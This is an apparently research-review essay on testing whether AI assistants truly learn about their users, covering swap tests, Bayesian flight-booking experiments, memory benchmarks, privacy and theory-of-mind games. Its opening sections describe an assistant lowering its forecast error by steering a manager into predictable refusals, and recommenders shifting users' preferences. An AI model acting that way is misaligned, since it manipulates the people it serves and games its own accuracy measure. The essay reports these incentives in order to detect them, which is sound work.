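Retraining is less of a problem when people respond only weakly to forecasts. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, under certain technical conditions, repeated retraining leads to the same stable model from any starting point. For a single probability scored with the Brier score, the proof requires that any change in the forecast change the frequency of refusals by a smaller amount. The drafting assistant doesn't meet this requirement, because moving its forecast from 0.49 to 0.51 reverses every draft.

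A stable model may not have the lowest possible error. If the manager follows 95 percent of drafted refusals but only 80 percent of drafted acceptances, an assistant can minimise its error by drafting refusals every time, whatever she wants. An agent trained only to forecast accurately over a long period could be rewarded for making its user predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish *learning* from *steering*, and one cannot tell from a falling error curve alone which has occurred.

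In 2022, Micah Carroll and colleagues examined a similar incentive in recommender systems trained to keep people engaged over long periods. Such a system can increase engagement by shifting users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Using records of past interactions, they trained a model to estimate how a new recommender would change users' preferences before it was deployed. They then compared this *induced preference shift* with a range of shifts they treated as safe, such as how preferences would drift without the system's interference. In simulations, recommenders trained to stay within the safe range avoided manipulative behaviour and still kept users engaged.

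The same comparison works for the manager. At randomly chosen events, the assistant can record its forecast without offering a draft or advice. If its skill is 0.5 on the replies it drafted and 0.1 on the others, most of its apparent knowledge came from influencing the reply it was predicting.

That check misses lasting changes. Ten weeks of drafted refusals may have made her more willing to refuse even when she writes alone. Detecting this requires a comparison group of managers whose assistants only observe, with everyone answering the same questions before and after. After a lasting change, the assistant's current picture of her can still be accurate and may predict her unaided replies very well, but partly because she became more like that picture.

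### A live swap test

The earlier swap tests exchanged profiles or finished predictions between people. A live version runs alongside a manager's real work. Before each event, three copies of the same assistant record forecasts, all with the same information about the event. One copy has the manager's own history, another has a different manager's history of equal length, and the third has no history. The results below are invented and assume that the generic baseline's Brier score stays at 0.24.

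| History given to the copy | Session 1 | Session 10 | Skill in session 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.125 |
| Another manager's | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Her own | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.5 |

The copy with no history improved a little, so her emails must have become easier to read, either because of what the clients asked or because she had adapted her style. The copy with another manager's history did better still, presumably because it had learned how managers in this company behave. Only the remaining improvement, from 0.18 to 0.12, depended on her history. The assistant's ordinary skill score would have been 0.5, although half of that required no knowledge of her.

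All three copies forecast the same events, so an unusually hard week affects all of them, and the differences between their scores vary much less than the scores themselves.

As in any swap test, the other manager should resemble her on paper. The two histories should be equally long, because a long history can affect a language model's answers regardless of its content. Researchers would also have to remove names and other details that reveal the mismatch, and get both managers' consent, since the agent would use one person's correspondence to make forecasts about another.

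The wrong person's history can make predictions worse than no history at all. If the other manager loves late changes, the copy with her history might score 0.30, worse than the copy with none. The gap between the right and wrong histories would then exaggerate what the assistant knows, so the copy with no history is the fairer comparison.

The swap test also doesn't rule out steering. The manager's own history includes every draft the assistant offered her, so that history would help a copy predict habits the assistant created. The copies should therefore make their forecasts without showing her any output, and researchers should still compare her with managers whose assistants only observe.

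Much of this is feasible at scale. Akbulut and colleagues' experiment with 992 people already compared chatbots with and without summaries of earlier conversations. Adding sealed forecasts and a group whose chatbots received someone else's summaries would have made it a short live swap test.

### Booking flights for a simulated stranger

Researchers can rule out most of the rival explanations at once by simulating the user. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) did this with a flight-booking task adapted from *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022). In the original task, players described the flights they wanted in their own words. Lin and colleagues pointed out that wording is evidence too, because someone who asks for "the JetBlue flight" reveals more than someone who just picks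 it. Qiu and colleagues removed the wording and kept only the choices.

In each of five rounds, the assistant sees three flights, each with a departure time, a duration, a number of stops and a price. It recommends one, and then learns which flight the user preferred. The simulated user has a hidden weight for each feature, from −1 to 1 in steps of a half, and always prefers the flight with the highest total:

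value of a flight = sum of (feature × the user's weight for that feature)

There are 624 possible users. After every round, the researchers test the assistant on 100 new sets of three flights without telling it the answers. Random guessing gets 33 percent right.

The yardstick is an ideal learner that follows *Bayes' rule*, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence:

new probability of a set of weights ∝ old probability × chance that a user with those weights would make this choice

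The ideal learner begins by treating all 624 users as equally likely. Since the users never make mistakes, the last factor is either 1 or 0. The learner rules out every set of weights that would have led to a different choice and divides the probability equally among the rest. Suppose a user picks a $150 flight that takes nearly 11 hours with two stops, over two flights that cost $290 and $370 and each take about five hours with one stop. The user may want a low price, a long flight or more stopovers. The learner keeps each possibility unless a later choice rules it out.

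This design largely rules out the rival explanations. The new test sets do not get easier from round to round, and the user neither adapts nor changes. General knowledge of travellers does not help, because for every user who wants cheap flights, another wants expensive ones. Any improvement between the first and fifth rounds must therefore come almost entirely from learning from the particular user's choices.

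| | After round 1 | After round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on correct answers | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the ideal learner's guesses | 57% | 76% |
| Ideal learner | 58% | 81% |

Most of the untrained models learned little or nothing after the first round. Llama 3 70B was the clearest exception, gaining 13 points compared with 8 for the 720 human participants. The ideal learner gained 23, so even the best of these models left much of the evidence unused. The models all date from 2024 or 2025, and current ones may do considerably better.

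Qiu and colleagues tried several ways to improve the untrained Gemma model's performance. Prompting it to reason step by step made little difference, and neither did giving it 30 rounds instead of five. They also had Gemma rate the user's preference for each feature, and then had an ordinary program choose flights from those ratings. The program was right 48 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for Gemma's own recommendations. When the researchers gave Gemma the ideal learner's conclusions about the user, the program's score rose to 62 percent, but Gemma's own recommendations reached only 38 percent. Gemma could describe the user fairly well but still fail to use that description when recommending flights, which is the gap between literal and functional theory of mind.

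### Learning from educated guesses

Training helped far more. The researchers fine-tuned three models on 6,240 five-round conversations, ten for each possible user. One version of each model learned from an assistant that always recommended the right flight, and another learned from the ideal learner, which often guessed wrong in the early rounds. All three models did better when they learned from the ideal learner. After five rounds, Llama 3 8B reached 75 percent, compared with 62 percent for the version trained on correct answers, and Qwen 2.5 7B reached 68 percent, compared with 53.

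A model learns more from the ideal learner's guesses, even when they are wrong, than from the right answers, because the guesses show what to conclude from the evidence so far. Nobody could know the right flight in round one, so a model trained to copy it learns to make a recommendation that the evidence doesn't yet support. Random mistakes don't help in the same way. Gemma reached only 45 percent when 40 percent of its training recommendations were wrong at random.

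Tests on other products make it less likely that the models just learned tricks specific to this set of people and flights, a possibility because the training covered every possible user. Without further training, the Gemma model that had learned from the ideal learner scored 66 percent on hotels, compared with 37 percent for the original. On real products from a shopping site, it scored 73 percent and the original 54 percent. A version trained directly on shopping scored 84 percent, so the skill transferred only partly.

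Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, retested the Gemma models and found the same ordering. The model trained on the ideal learner's guesses chose the same flight as the ideal learner 84 percent of the time, and the one trained on correct answers did so 69 percent of the time. When the first model disagreed with the ideal learner, it usually leaned towards the learner's second choice. Changing the order of the earlier rounds made no significant difference, as should be true of a system that weighs all its evidence. (They also found traces of the ideal learner's beliefs in the model's internal activity.)

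In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026), a language model learns from a Bayesian teacher to recommend films. Before each recommendation, it writes out its estimate of the user's eight hidden weights and the value of every candidate film under those weights. A researcher could therefore plot separate learning curves for the model's recommendations and its estimates of the user's weights.

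### Real travellers

Simulated users are perfectly consistent and equally likely to have any preferences. To see what changes with real people, Qiu and colleagues asked 500 participants to state their preferences about flights and then choose one flight from each of five sets of three. They shuffled the order of the sets for each person so that no set always came last, when people might be paying less attention.

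With real participants, the untrained models did well after a single round but did not improve after that. Most participants wanted cheaper flights, so a model could do well by assuming that everyone did. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* describes this assumption as a common default in untrained models. To check this explanation, the researchers went back to simulated users but kept only the sets of preferences that real participants had stated. Untrained Gemma's accuracy rose from 37 percent to about 60 percent, although the model was no better at learning.

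The flat curve showed that the untrained models were relying on what most travellers want. Their final scores alone could have been mistaken for evidence that they understood their users. Untrained Gemma also did worse the further a simulated user's preferences were from its initial assumptions, so its errors mainly affected unusual travellers.

The trained models improved from round to round with real people, though they and the ideal learner were less accurate than with simulated users. People's choices matched their own stated preferences only 60 percent of the time, which limits how well anyone can predict them from those preferences. The models trained on the ideal learner's guesses predicted real people better than the ideal learner did. Its strict version of Bayes' rule assumes that users always choose according to their preferences, so one careless choice can make it discard the right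 answer, while the language models were less affected by such choices.

In another test, the researchers replaced people's actual choices on new sets of flights with the choices their stated preferences implied. Untrained Gemma started ahead of the other systems because it had a good idea of what travellers in general want, but seeing a particular traveller's choices made its predictions worse with each round. The participants spent about six minutes on the task, so these curves cover a much shorter acquaintance than the weeks or months an assistant spends with its user.

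## Does an agent's memory hold an accurate picture of its user?

An assistant that works with a manager for three months exchanges far more text with her than a language model can conveniently reread before every reply. Most of its information about her therefore has to come from memory, a store of text that persists between sessions. Researchers can read this text, so it is the easiest kind of user model to check directly.

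### Writing, merging and retrieving

A memory system *writes* when it selects what to keep from a conversation and in what form. It *merges* when it combines, corrects or deletes entries based on new ones. When the manager asks for something, it *retrieves* a few entries that seem relevant and adds them to the model's prompt. The simplest design keeps every message word for word. *QUMem* (2026) describes Mem0 as extracting information about the user, then adding, updating and deleting entries. A-Mem uses a language model to write linked notes and revise them as new ones arrive.

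Suppose the manager fears that her best engineer will resign. The assistant's memory of this can fail at several stages. She may never mention the fear. If she does, the assistant may save only that she wanted help with an email, or save a more flattering version because she likes it. It may later merge the entry into a vague note that she is often stressed, or keep the entry after the engineer has signed a new contract. Even if the entry is accurate, the assistant may not find it when she asks about Friday's schedule, because the entry doesn't mention schedules.

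### Reconstructing a person from the store

Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MEMAUDIT*, tested how much of a person survives these steps:

1. They generated 50 simulated users and gave each one 31 hidden traits. These covered skills, knowledge, past episodes, views of themselves and preferences about how an assistant should help.
2. For each trait, a language model wrote a request for help that might bring the trait out without naming it. For a user who knows the local roads well, the request was for help putting a few stops in a sensible order. A second model saw only the request and the type of trait, and rejected any request that gave the trait away.
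3. The simulated user worked through all 31 requests with an assistant, whose memory carried over from one to the next.
4. Another model, the reader, saw only the memory and described each trait in at most 15 words. A judge scored each description from 0 to 1.

The reader received either the whole store or only the five entries that the system's own search returned for each trait.

| Memory system | Tasks completed | Recovery from the whole store | Recovery from five entries |
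|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 0 | none |
| Every message, word for word | 99.9% | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Linked notes (A-Mem) | 99.9% | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Extracted facts (Mem0) | 99.9% | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Trained memory manager (Mem-T) | 99.9% | not comparable | 0.47 |

(Mem-T's store was usually too long for the reader to take in at once.)

Assistants without memory completed nearly every task, because users supplied whatever the task needed as they went along. Task completion therefore doesn't measure here whether an assistant has learned about its user.

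The complete record, in the table's second row, keeps every message and so loses nothing, yet the reader recovered only 0.62 from it. The missing 0.38 must come from traits that the conversations didn't reveal clearly enough, from the reader's failure to infer them, or from the judge's strictness. The other two systems with comparable scores came within about 0.01 of the complete record, so their writing and merging seem to have lost very little information. Ma and colleagues attribute most failures to memory, because a judge thought that the user had disclosed enough. But they report nearly as many such failures for the complete record (481 of 1,550 traits) as for A-Mem (500) and Mem0 (494).

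Retrieval lost more information. The user who knew the local roads had mentioned particular towns and streets, and the reader found them when given the whole store. But when the researchers searched A-Mem's store for the user's "geographic knowledge", the top results were about how to word messages to customers, and the reader answered "unknown". This is a harsh test of search, because an assistant planning a real route would search with words from the request and might well find the right entries.

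Some kinds of trait were much harder to recover than others. From five entries, the reader scored 0.72 to 0.74 on preferences about how to be helped, but only 0.23 to 0.35 on past episodes. Users state such preferences often and plainly, but they may mention an episode only once, and its meaning is easy to miss. For example, one simulated pupil had realised that asking questions works better than pretending to understand. The pupil asked for help with a worksheet and admitted to feeling dumb for not knowing the answer straight away. From the memories, the reader inferred tips for doing worksheets instead. The pupil never stated the insight outright, so the error may be partly due to the conversation.

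A past episode might matter more than any of the manager's preferences. An assistant could easily learn that she likes short emails, but it might hear only once that a late change ruined a launch two years ago. That episode would explain why she refuses late changes now.

### What would a guess at the typical user score?

Ma and colleagues do not report a generic baseline. Their version without memory scores 0 only because the reader must answer "unknown" when it has no evidence, and the judge must score that answer 0. A reader that guessed the typical user's traits would presumably do better. Many of the hidden traits in the published examples describe practical people who want direct help, so the same guess might earn partial credit for many users.

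The size of that credit matters a great deal. A memory with a score of 0.62 would close just over half of the gap between guessing and a perfect score if guessing the typical user scored 0.2, but only about a quarter if guessing scored 0.5. The researchers chose traits on which each user had a distinctive position, which should keep the guessing score down, but nobody knows by how much.

Another experiment suggests that a model could score well by guessing. Ma and colleagues asked a model to answer questions as each user would, using only five retrieved entries. Its answers scored 4.15 to 4.23 out of 5 for consistency with the user's persona. A model with no information about the user scored 3.88, though the questions may have helped this model because the researchers built them from the persona.

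Without a baseline, we also can't tell whether preferences scored higher than episodes because they are easier to remember or because they are easier to guess. Comparisons between memory systems are more reliable because all the systems were tested on the same users, but they still depend partly on how often the reader said "unknown" instead of guessing. The researchers released their data, so anyone could run the two missing checks by making the reader guess without any memory and by giving it another user's memory.

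### Preferences that change

A memory that was accurate when written can become inaccurate when the user changes. In *HORIZONBENCH*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) simulated 360 users over six months, with an average of about 4,300 messages each. Sometimes a life event changed some of a user's preferences, and the user mentioned the event but not the new preferences. A model later read the whole history and chose which of five replies best fit the user's current preferences. When the relevant preference had changed, one of the wrong replies matched the old preference.

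| | Unchanged preferences | Changed preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.8% | 51.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.3% | 38.4% |
| GPT-5 | 15.4% | 12.2% |
| Average of 25 models | 27.9% | 25.1% |

Opus 4.5 scored highest of the 25 models, at 52.8 percent overall. All 25 did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. When they got changed preferences wrong, they chose the outdated reply more than a third of the time, compared with a quarter if their errors were random. Shortening the history to two weeks or less widened the average gap between changed and unchanged preferences to 5.7 points, and the outdated reply made up 48 percent of the errors. The models evidently tend to stick with what a user said first.

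Still, the gap in the main test is only 2.7 points. Most of the difficulty was there even when nothing had changed.

### A filter that distorts the chance level

Ten of the 25 models scored below 20 percent, the score expected from picking one of five replies at random. Li and colleagues attribute this to the outdated replies. But eight models also scored below 20 percent on unchanged preferences, where there was no outdated reply to choose.

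The way the researchers selected questions is a better explanation. They wanted questions that nobody could answer without the history, so they tested each one on five models that lacked the full history and kept it only if all five got it wrong. Of 45,006 questions, 9.4 percent passed. If the models had guessed independently at random, about 33 percent would have passed (0.8⁵), so the models were often right without the full history.

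The filter removes every question on which the best-sounding reply is also the right one. Suppose a model always picks the best-sounding reply and is right on 40 questions out of 100. The filter removes those 40, so the model scores 0 on the remaining 60. A model that picks at random would still score 20 percent, but language models don't pick at random, so their baseline on these questions is probably well below that.

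The 25 models that Li and colleagues tested included four of the five filtering models. These four had answered all of these questions wrong without the full history, and they scored between 15 and 26 percent with it. Some of that rise may be ordinary variation between runs, but a score of 15 percent could still reflect some use of the history. A fair comparison would test every model on the same questions with and without the history, but Li and colleagues do not report one.

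The headline score also depends strongly on how strict the filter is. On questions from one of the three models used to generate the data, Opus 4.5 scored 53 percent, but it scored 74 percent when only three of the five filtering models had to have failed a question for it to be kept.

### Is the marked answer right?

The filter is also more likely to keep faulty questions. If the researchers have marked the wrong reply as correct, capable models will tend to choose a different reply and be scored as wrong.

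The sample question from Li and colleagues seems to have this fault. A restaurant owner in Philadelphia likes encouragement in the form of stories. Then her restaurant burns down, she wins a heritage award and she runs for the city council, after which she is supposed to prefer step-by-step action plans. The night before a radio debate, she asks for a confidence boost. The reply marked correct begins "Picture the Liberty Bell: cracked, loud, impossible to ignore" and offers her a short mantra. It contains no steps, and its imagery is closer to the storytelling she supposedly no longer prefers. Another reply, marked wrong, tells her to check her posture and suggests an opening line. That looks more like a plan, so a model that had followed the change perfectly could reasonably choose it.

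It is also unclear how anyone could infer the change. The software picked which preferences would change, then asked a language model to invent an event to explain the change. A fire and an election campaign might make someone want action plans, but they might also make her want comforting stories even more.

One question is weak evidence about all 4,245, but human results support the same conclusion. During development, three people answered each of about 900 questions, and their majority choice matched the marked answer only 56 to 64 percent of the time. Li and colleagues found that some replies didn't express the intended preference, so they changed their prompts. Opus 4.5's score of 52.8 percent is not far below the human range, so the benchmark may leave less room for improvement than that score suggests.

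### Newer models and other scoring rules

The 25 models all date from early 2026 or before, and later work offers only indirect evidence about newer ones. *CAPTURE* (2026) ran several memory systems on the same simulated users and reports that the best two revised beliefs with an accuracy of 0.78 to 0.79. It used a different measure, so these figures can't be compared with 52.8 percent. *UserToolBench* (2026) includes a small preliminary test in which a model must call software tools in line with a user's latest preference. GPT-5.4 got the whole sequence of calls exactly right 30 percent of the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro 38 percent and GLM-5 49 percent. One wrong detail counts as failure, so these scores don't measure only how well a model tracks preferences.

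The users in that test came from PersonaMem, an earlier benchmark by Jiang, Hao and colleagues (2025). In PersonaMem, a model has to choose the reply that suits a user whose circumstances and tastes have changed over many conversations. The leading models then were right about half the time. Such a test scores only the choice of reply, so a wrong answer doesn't show whether the user's preference was missing from the model's memory, out of date, or correct but not applied.

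Other benchmarks test more directly whether a system knows the user's current state. *DynamicMem* (2026) gives a system between 3 and 15 months of a simulated user's app records, and gives credit only if it has replaced outdated values. Genies' *When Memory Spans Months* describes the Memora benchmark, which also deducts points when a system reuses facts that are no longer true. Without this penalty, a system could mention both the old preference and the new one and still get credit for the new one.

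A preference can also be current but irrelevant. The manager may want blunt emails to clients and gentle ones to her engineer. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) found that systems that search a memory store rarely supplied the applicable preference when the agent had to make a decision. Keeping preferences in a file made the agent better at choosing the right one, but the agent also applied preferences where they didn't belong. Tests therefore need situations where the agent should ignore what it remembers.

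### Switching memory on and off

Another approach is to measure what the memory is worth to the user. Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues (2026), in *MULTISESSIONCOLLAB*, had 100 simulated users solve problems with an assistant over 20 sessions for each of five problem sets. Each user had three preferences about the assistant's conduct, such as wanting the main points at the end. Users made progress only when a reply was both helpful and in the style they preferred. Otherwise they stopped to correct the assistant. The results for one model, Llama 3.3 70B, were:

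| Memory | Problems solved | Corrections per session | Messages per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 2.98 | 16.0 |
| Mem0 | 43.3% | 2.19 | 15.1 |
| Notes on how to work with the user | 46.4% | 1.96 | 14.5 |

The notes helped more than Mem0's entries, which tended to record facts about the problems, but users still had to correct the assistant about twice a session. Mehri and colleagues also gave some assistants the user's exact preferences, expecting this to set an upper limit on performance. Assistants that had learned from experience did about as well, and sometimes better. The researchers think the learned notes included useful detail about when and how to apply each preference. A complete and correct list of preferences is therefore not enough for good conduct, so these scores do not measure how accurate the memory is.

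The size of the benefit depends on a rule the researchers chose, which may not match real people, who can learn something from a reply even if its style annoys them. The benefit might also come partly from general lessons about helping people with problems. Giving the assistant notes on a different user would test that.

In *PAST-Bench*, Xue, Ding and colleagues (2026) paid more attention to where improvement comes from. Their agents worked through 204 short tasks, grouped into 26 scenarios, and started each task in a fresh session. They compared runs in which the agent could use what it had saved from earlier tasks with runs in which it couldn't, keeping the prompt, tools and grading the same. With memory on, the average score of seven models rose by 0.13 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1.

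Xue and colleagues also checked the records to see whether the agent had saved, found and updated the relevant information. Two agent frameworks, Hermes and nanobot, both gained 0.13 with memory on when they used the same underlying model, but the records supported the gain better for Hermes (0.64, against 0.57 for nanobot). A third framework, Agent-Zero, did worse with memory on. Xue and colleagues accept that such records are not proof, and suggest deleting, replacing or corrupting a saved item to see whether the agent's behaviour changes.

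Some of their tasks required an agent to replace old information after a correction. GLM-5.1 scored 0.53 on these with memory off and 0.90 with it on. That is far better than the results on HorizonBench, probably in large part because the new information was stated outright. An assistant may therefore keep up quite well when a manager says she has changed her mind, but much less well when she doesn't mention it.

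PAST-Bench tests an agent's knowledge of its user less than its focus on personal agents might suggest. Many of its tasks concern technical procedures that an agent would need to remember for any user. Turning memory off removes these procedures along with everything the agent knows about the user, whereas a swap test would replace the memory with an equally rich one about someone else.

### Can simulated users stand in for real ones?

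No real user could list all their traits or date every change in their preferences, so researchers simulate users for whom they know both.

The simulated users may be unusually easy to know, however. Ma and colleagues told theirs to volunteer past events that resembled the current problem. Mehri and colleagues' users spelled out a preference whenever the assistant violated it, while a real manager might rewrite the email without comment. In Ma and colleagues' study, a single model, GPT-5.4 mini, also wrote the traits, played the users, wrote the assistant's replies, read the memory and judged the result. When reading, it may readily recognise the hints it would drop when playing, for example, a careful person. Four other judges mostly agreed on which systems did best, but they scored the same descriptions, so their agreement doesn't rule out the possibility that the simulated user and the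 memory reader relied on the same stereotypes.

Simulated users can also be too hard to know, if their preferences change for reasons that no person would guess.

There is little evidence from real people. Mehri and colleagues had 19 participants complete three sessions with each kind of assistant, with and without memory. By the third session, the typical conversation took 4 to 6 turns with memory and 8 to 10 without. But the participants were acting out preferences the researchers had given them, so the study shows that memory can retain instructions from real people, but not whether it can learn what they are like. *CAPTURE* collected more natural conversation histories from 40 people, who each had four to six sessions with an assistant over two to three weeks.

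A stronger test could adapt Ma and colleagues' method. Managers would privately answer questions about their habits, worries and important past experiences, before and after three months with an assistant. A reader would then try to infer each manager's answers with that manager's memory store, with a similar manager's store and with no store. The difference in accuracy between the first condition and the other two would measure how much the memory holds about that particular manager.

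### The privacy cost

If a researcher can reconstruct a person from a memory store, so can anyone else who obtains it, such as an employer, a thief or a company trying to sell that person something. The requests in Ma and colleagues' study concerned repairs, routes and school worksheets and never asked about the hidden traits, but the reader recovered a good deal about them. Ma and colleagues warn that better memory increases the risk of profiling when people haven't consented or cannot inspect and delete what a system has stored.

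Their results also show that the privacy risk depends on everything in the store, since an intruder can read all of it, while the benefit depends on the few entries the assistant usually retrieves. Recovery from Mem0 was 0.61 when the whole store was read, but only 0.47 through its own search. Improving the search would therefore make the assistant more useful without storing more about the user.

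Storing less text doesn't seem to protect people much. Mem0 stored about 42,000 characters per user, and the reader recovered almost as much from them as from the complete record of about 107,000. A good summary of a person may even be more convenient for an intruder than months of raw messages. The missing baseline matters here too, because a store exposes very little if a stranger can only use it to guess what most people are like.

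*Personalize-then-Store* (2026) proposes asking users to opt in and to approve entries before the system saves them. The manager could then reject a note about her fear of losing the engineer. Her memory store would be a less accurate picture of her and would score lower on any test that rewards completeness, even though the assistant had done what she wanted. Approval protects her less against inference, because entries that each look harmless may together reveal the fear. It also doesn't protect the engineer, who may appear throughout the manager's memory store without ever having used the assistant.

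## Do good results and satisfied users show understanding?

A finished task is evidence that an assistant understands a person only if an agent that didn't know the person would have done it worse. In the memory audit described earlier, assistants with no memory at all finished nearly every task. Companies may still infer understanding from finished tasks and user ratings, because these are much easier to collect than tests of an assistant's predictions. An assistant that understands a manager should also help her get more done and make her feel understood.

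### Predicting a partner and playing well

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that most tests of language models measure only whether a model predicts its partner correctly (literal theory of mind), not whether it acts well towards that partner (functional theory of mind). We usually assume that people who can do the first can also do the second, since someone who expects an opponent to play Rock will play Paper. They tested whether the same holds for language models.

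In their simplest game, a model played 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against a partner that made the same move every time. A win earned 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. They measured literal theory of mind by how often the model predicted the partner's move, and functional theory of mind by *regret*:

regret = sum over all rounds of (points from the best response to this partner − points the model earned)

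If a partner always plays Rock, a model that always plays Paper earns 1 point a round and has no regret. A model that moves at random wins, ties and loses equally often, so it averages 0 points and has a regret of 1 per round. Game theorists recommend random play against an unknown opponent because nobody can exploit it. Random play resembles the polite, competent manner that suits almost any manager, since it does equally well with every partner and ignores what the partner has revealed.

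| Player | Moves predicted correctly | Regret per round if it had acted on its predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Llama 2 70B almost always predicted its opponent's next move correctly, but still played about as badly as a random player. A learning program that only records what each move has earned so far beat every language model in this test.

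To check whether the models had failed to connect two separate tasks, the researchers put a prediction of the partner's move into the model's prompt before it chose its own. Mixtral's regret was still 0.64 when those predictions were right 92 percent of the time. The researchers also told a newer model, Llama 3 70B, the partner's actual next move. Its regret was 0.24, and 0.15 when the prompt also stressed earning as many points as possible. The learning program did better than that, although it had to discover both the partner's habit and the scoring rules by trial and error.

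The newest model they tested was a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, from early 2025, which reasons at length before it answers. It also played two other games. In the Battle of the Sexes, both players gain by choosing the same option but each prefers a different one, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma each player is tempted to defect. Some partners always made the same move, while others played in the style of tit-for-tat, reacting to what the model had done. (The games use different points, so regrets are comparable only within a game.)

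| Game and partner | Learning program's regret | DeepSeek-R1 model's regret |
|---|---|---|
| Rock, Paper, Scissors: same move | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Rock, Paper, Scissors: reacts | 0.22 | 0.91 |
| Battle of the Sexes: same move | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Battle of the Sexes: reacts | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: same move | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: reacts | 0.25 | 4.79 |

Reasoning nearly closed the gap between prediction and play with partners that never change, but did not reliably close it with partners that react. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with a reacting partner, the model predicted 89 percent of the moves, and a sensible response to its own predictions would have cut its regret from 4.79 to 0.95. Against the unchanging partner in Rock, Paper, Scissors, by contrast, it played almost perfectly but predicted only 64 percent of the moves. Models from late 2026 reason far better than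 this one and may well have mastered games this small, but that would not show how well they adapt to a person, who reacts to far more than the last move.

Riemer and colleagues also offer a way to check whether a task can reveal knowledge of a partner. It takes the best response to one randomly chosen partner and measures its regret against another, meaning how far it falls short of the best response to that second partner. In Rock, Paper, Scissors, the best response to Rock is Paper, which has a regret of 0 against Rock, 1 against Paper and 2 against Scissors. The average is 1 per round, so the best response depends heavily on the partner. If the average is near zero, the same response suits every partner, and success doesn't show whether the agent knows this one. Much office work is like that, since a correct spreadsheet is correct for every manager. But a reply to a client who wants a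 late change may suit one manager and infuriate another.

Regret is hard to calculate in practice because nobody knows the best possible way to help a real manager. Riemer and colleagues point out that researchers can compare total rewards instead. The best possible total is the same for any two assistants working with the same partner, so subtracting it would not change which one did better.

### Does predicting a partner help with joint work?

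If models don't use what they could predict, an obvious remedy is to make them predict their partner before every action. In *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026) tried this on 1,000 simulated household tasks, such as moving plates from a dining table to the kitchen. A robot and a simulated human, each controlled by its own copy of the same language model, worked together but couldn't talk to each other.

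The researchers turned two kinds of shared information and a prediction step on and off in every combination. With the first kind of information, an agent could see what its partner was doing when they were in the same room. With the second, the two could pool what they knew about where objects were. The prediction step required each agent to predict its partner's next action before choosing its own. The table gives the share of tasks completed with neither kind of shared information and with both.

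| Model | Neither, no prediction | Neither, forced prediction | Both, no prediction | Both, forced prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.9% | 55.0% | 62.3% | 57.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0% | 72.9% | 77.5% | 72.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 80.4% | 76.0% | 81.1% | 78.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 82.3% | 75.2% | 82.4% | 80.0% |

Across four models and four combinations of shared information, forced prediction lowered success by 2.1 to 7.1 points in 15 of 16 cases. Each figure comes from a single run, so any one difference could be partly luck, but luck is unlikely to explain such a consistent pattern.

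Seeing what a partner was doing helped the agents more than predicting it. When DeepSeek's agents could see each other's activity, the share of their actions that moved things unnecessarily fell from 38 to 28 percent. Sharing what they knew about objects mostly saved time, shortening Gemini's tasks by a quarter. An agent that sees its partner carrying the plates can leave them alone without any idea of what the partner wants. Similarly, an assistant that notices the manager has opened the schedule can avoid editing it at the same time, and the two will seem to work together smoothly.

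Szlatincsán and colleagues suspect that predicting did harm because agents committed too early, leaving jobs undone that they expected the partner to do. The results for DeepSeek fit this explanation. As its agents got more information, the robot's accuracy at naming the human's type of action rose from 28 to 49 percent, and the harm from forced prediction fell from 7.1 points to 2.4. Better predictions might therefore eventually help. The instruction to predict also made the prompts longer and added a description of what the partner could do, and either might have distracted the models.

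Even those accuracy figures overstate how well the models anticipate a partner's actions, because they count a prediction as correct if it names what the partner is already doing. If the partner is walking to a table and the agent "predicts" walking to a table, it has only recognised the current action. Counting only the partner's next choice lowered accuracy by 36.5 percent on average. Models with complete knowledge of every object in the house scored at most 46 percent, and that was for predicting only the type of action. Tests of an assistant should also separate prediction from recognition, for example by not giving much credit for predicting that a manager will refuse a client when she has already begun typing the refusal.

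Mentions of the partner and task success were also unreliable signs of partner modelling. Without forced prediction, the stronger models mentioned their partner more often in their reasoning. Once the models had to make predictions, mentions rose to between 55 and 100 percent, but success fell. DeepSeek completed the most tasks even though its robot, when it had the least information, predicted its partner worse than any other robot in the study. It seems to have succeeded because it was good at household tasks.

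This experiment doesn't measure how well an agent knows an individual, because every partner was another copy of the same model. It does show that two agents can coordinate well while knowing little about each other.

### Does better theory of mind help people?

Other researchers have tried to improve models' theory of mind directly, usually judging the result by questions about stories. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, took four such methods and tested them in conversation. Two methods change the prompt: one tells the model to think ahead and reflect, and the other tells it to take the user's perspective. The other two train the model further, by supervised examples or by reinforcement learning. All of them raised scores on story-based tests for the models the researchers used, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. (They could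 not apply reinforcement learning to GPT-4o.)

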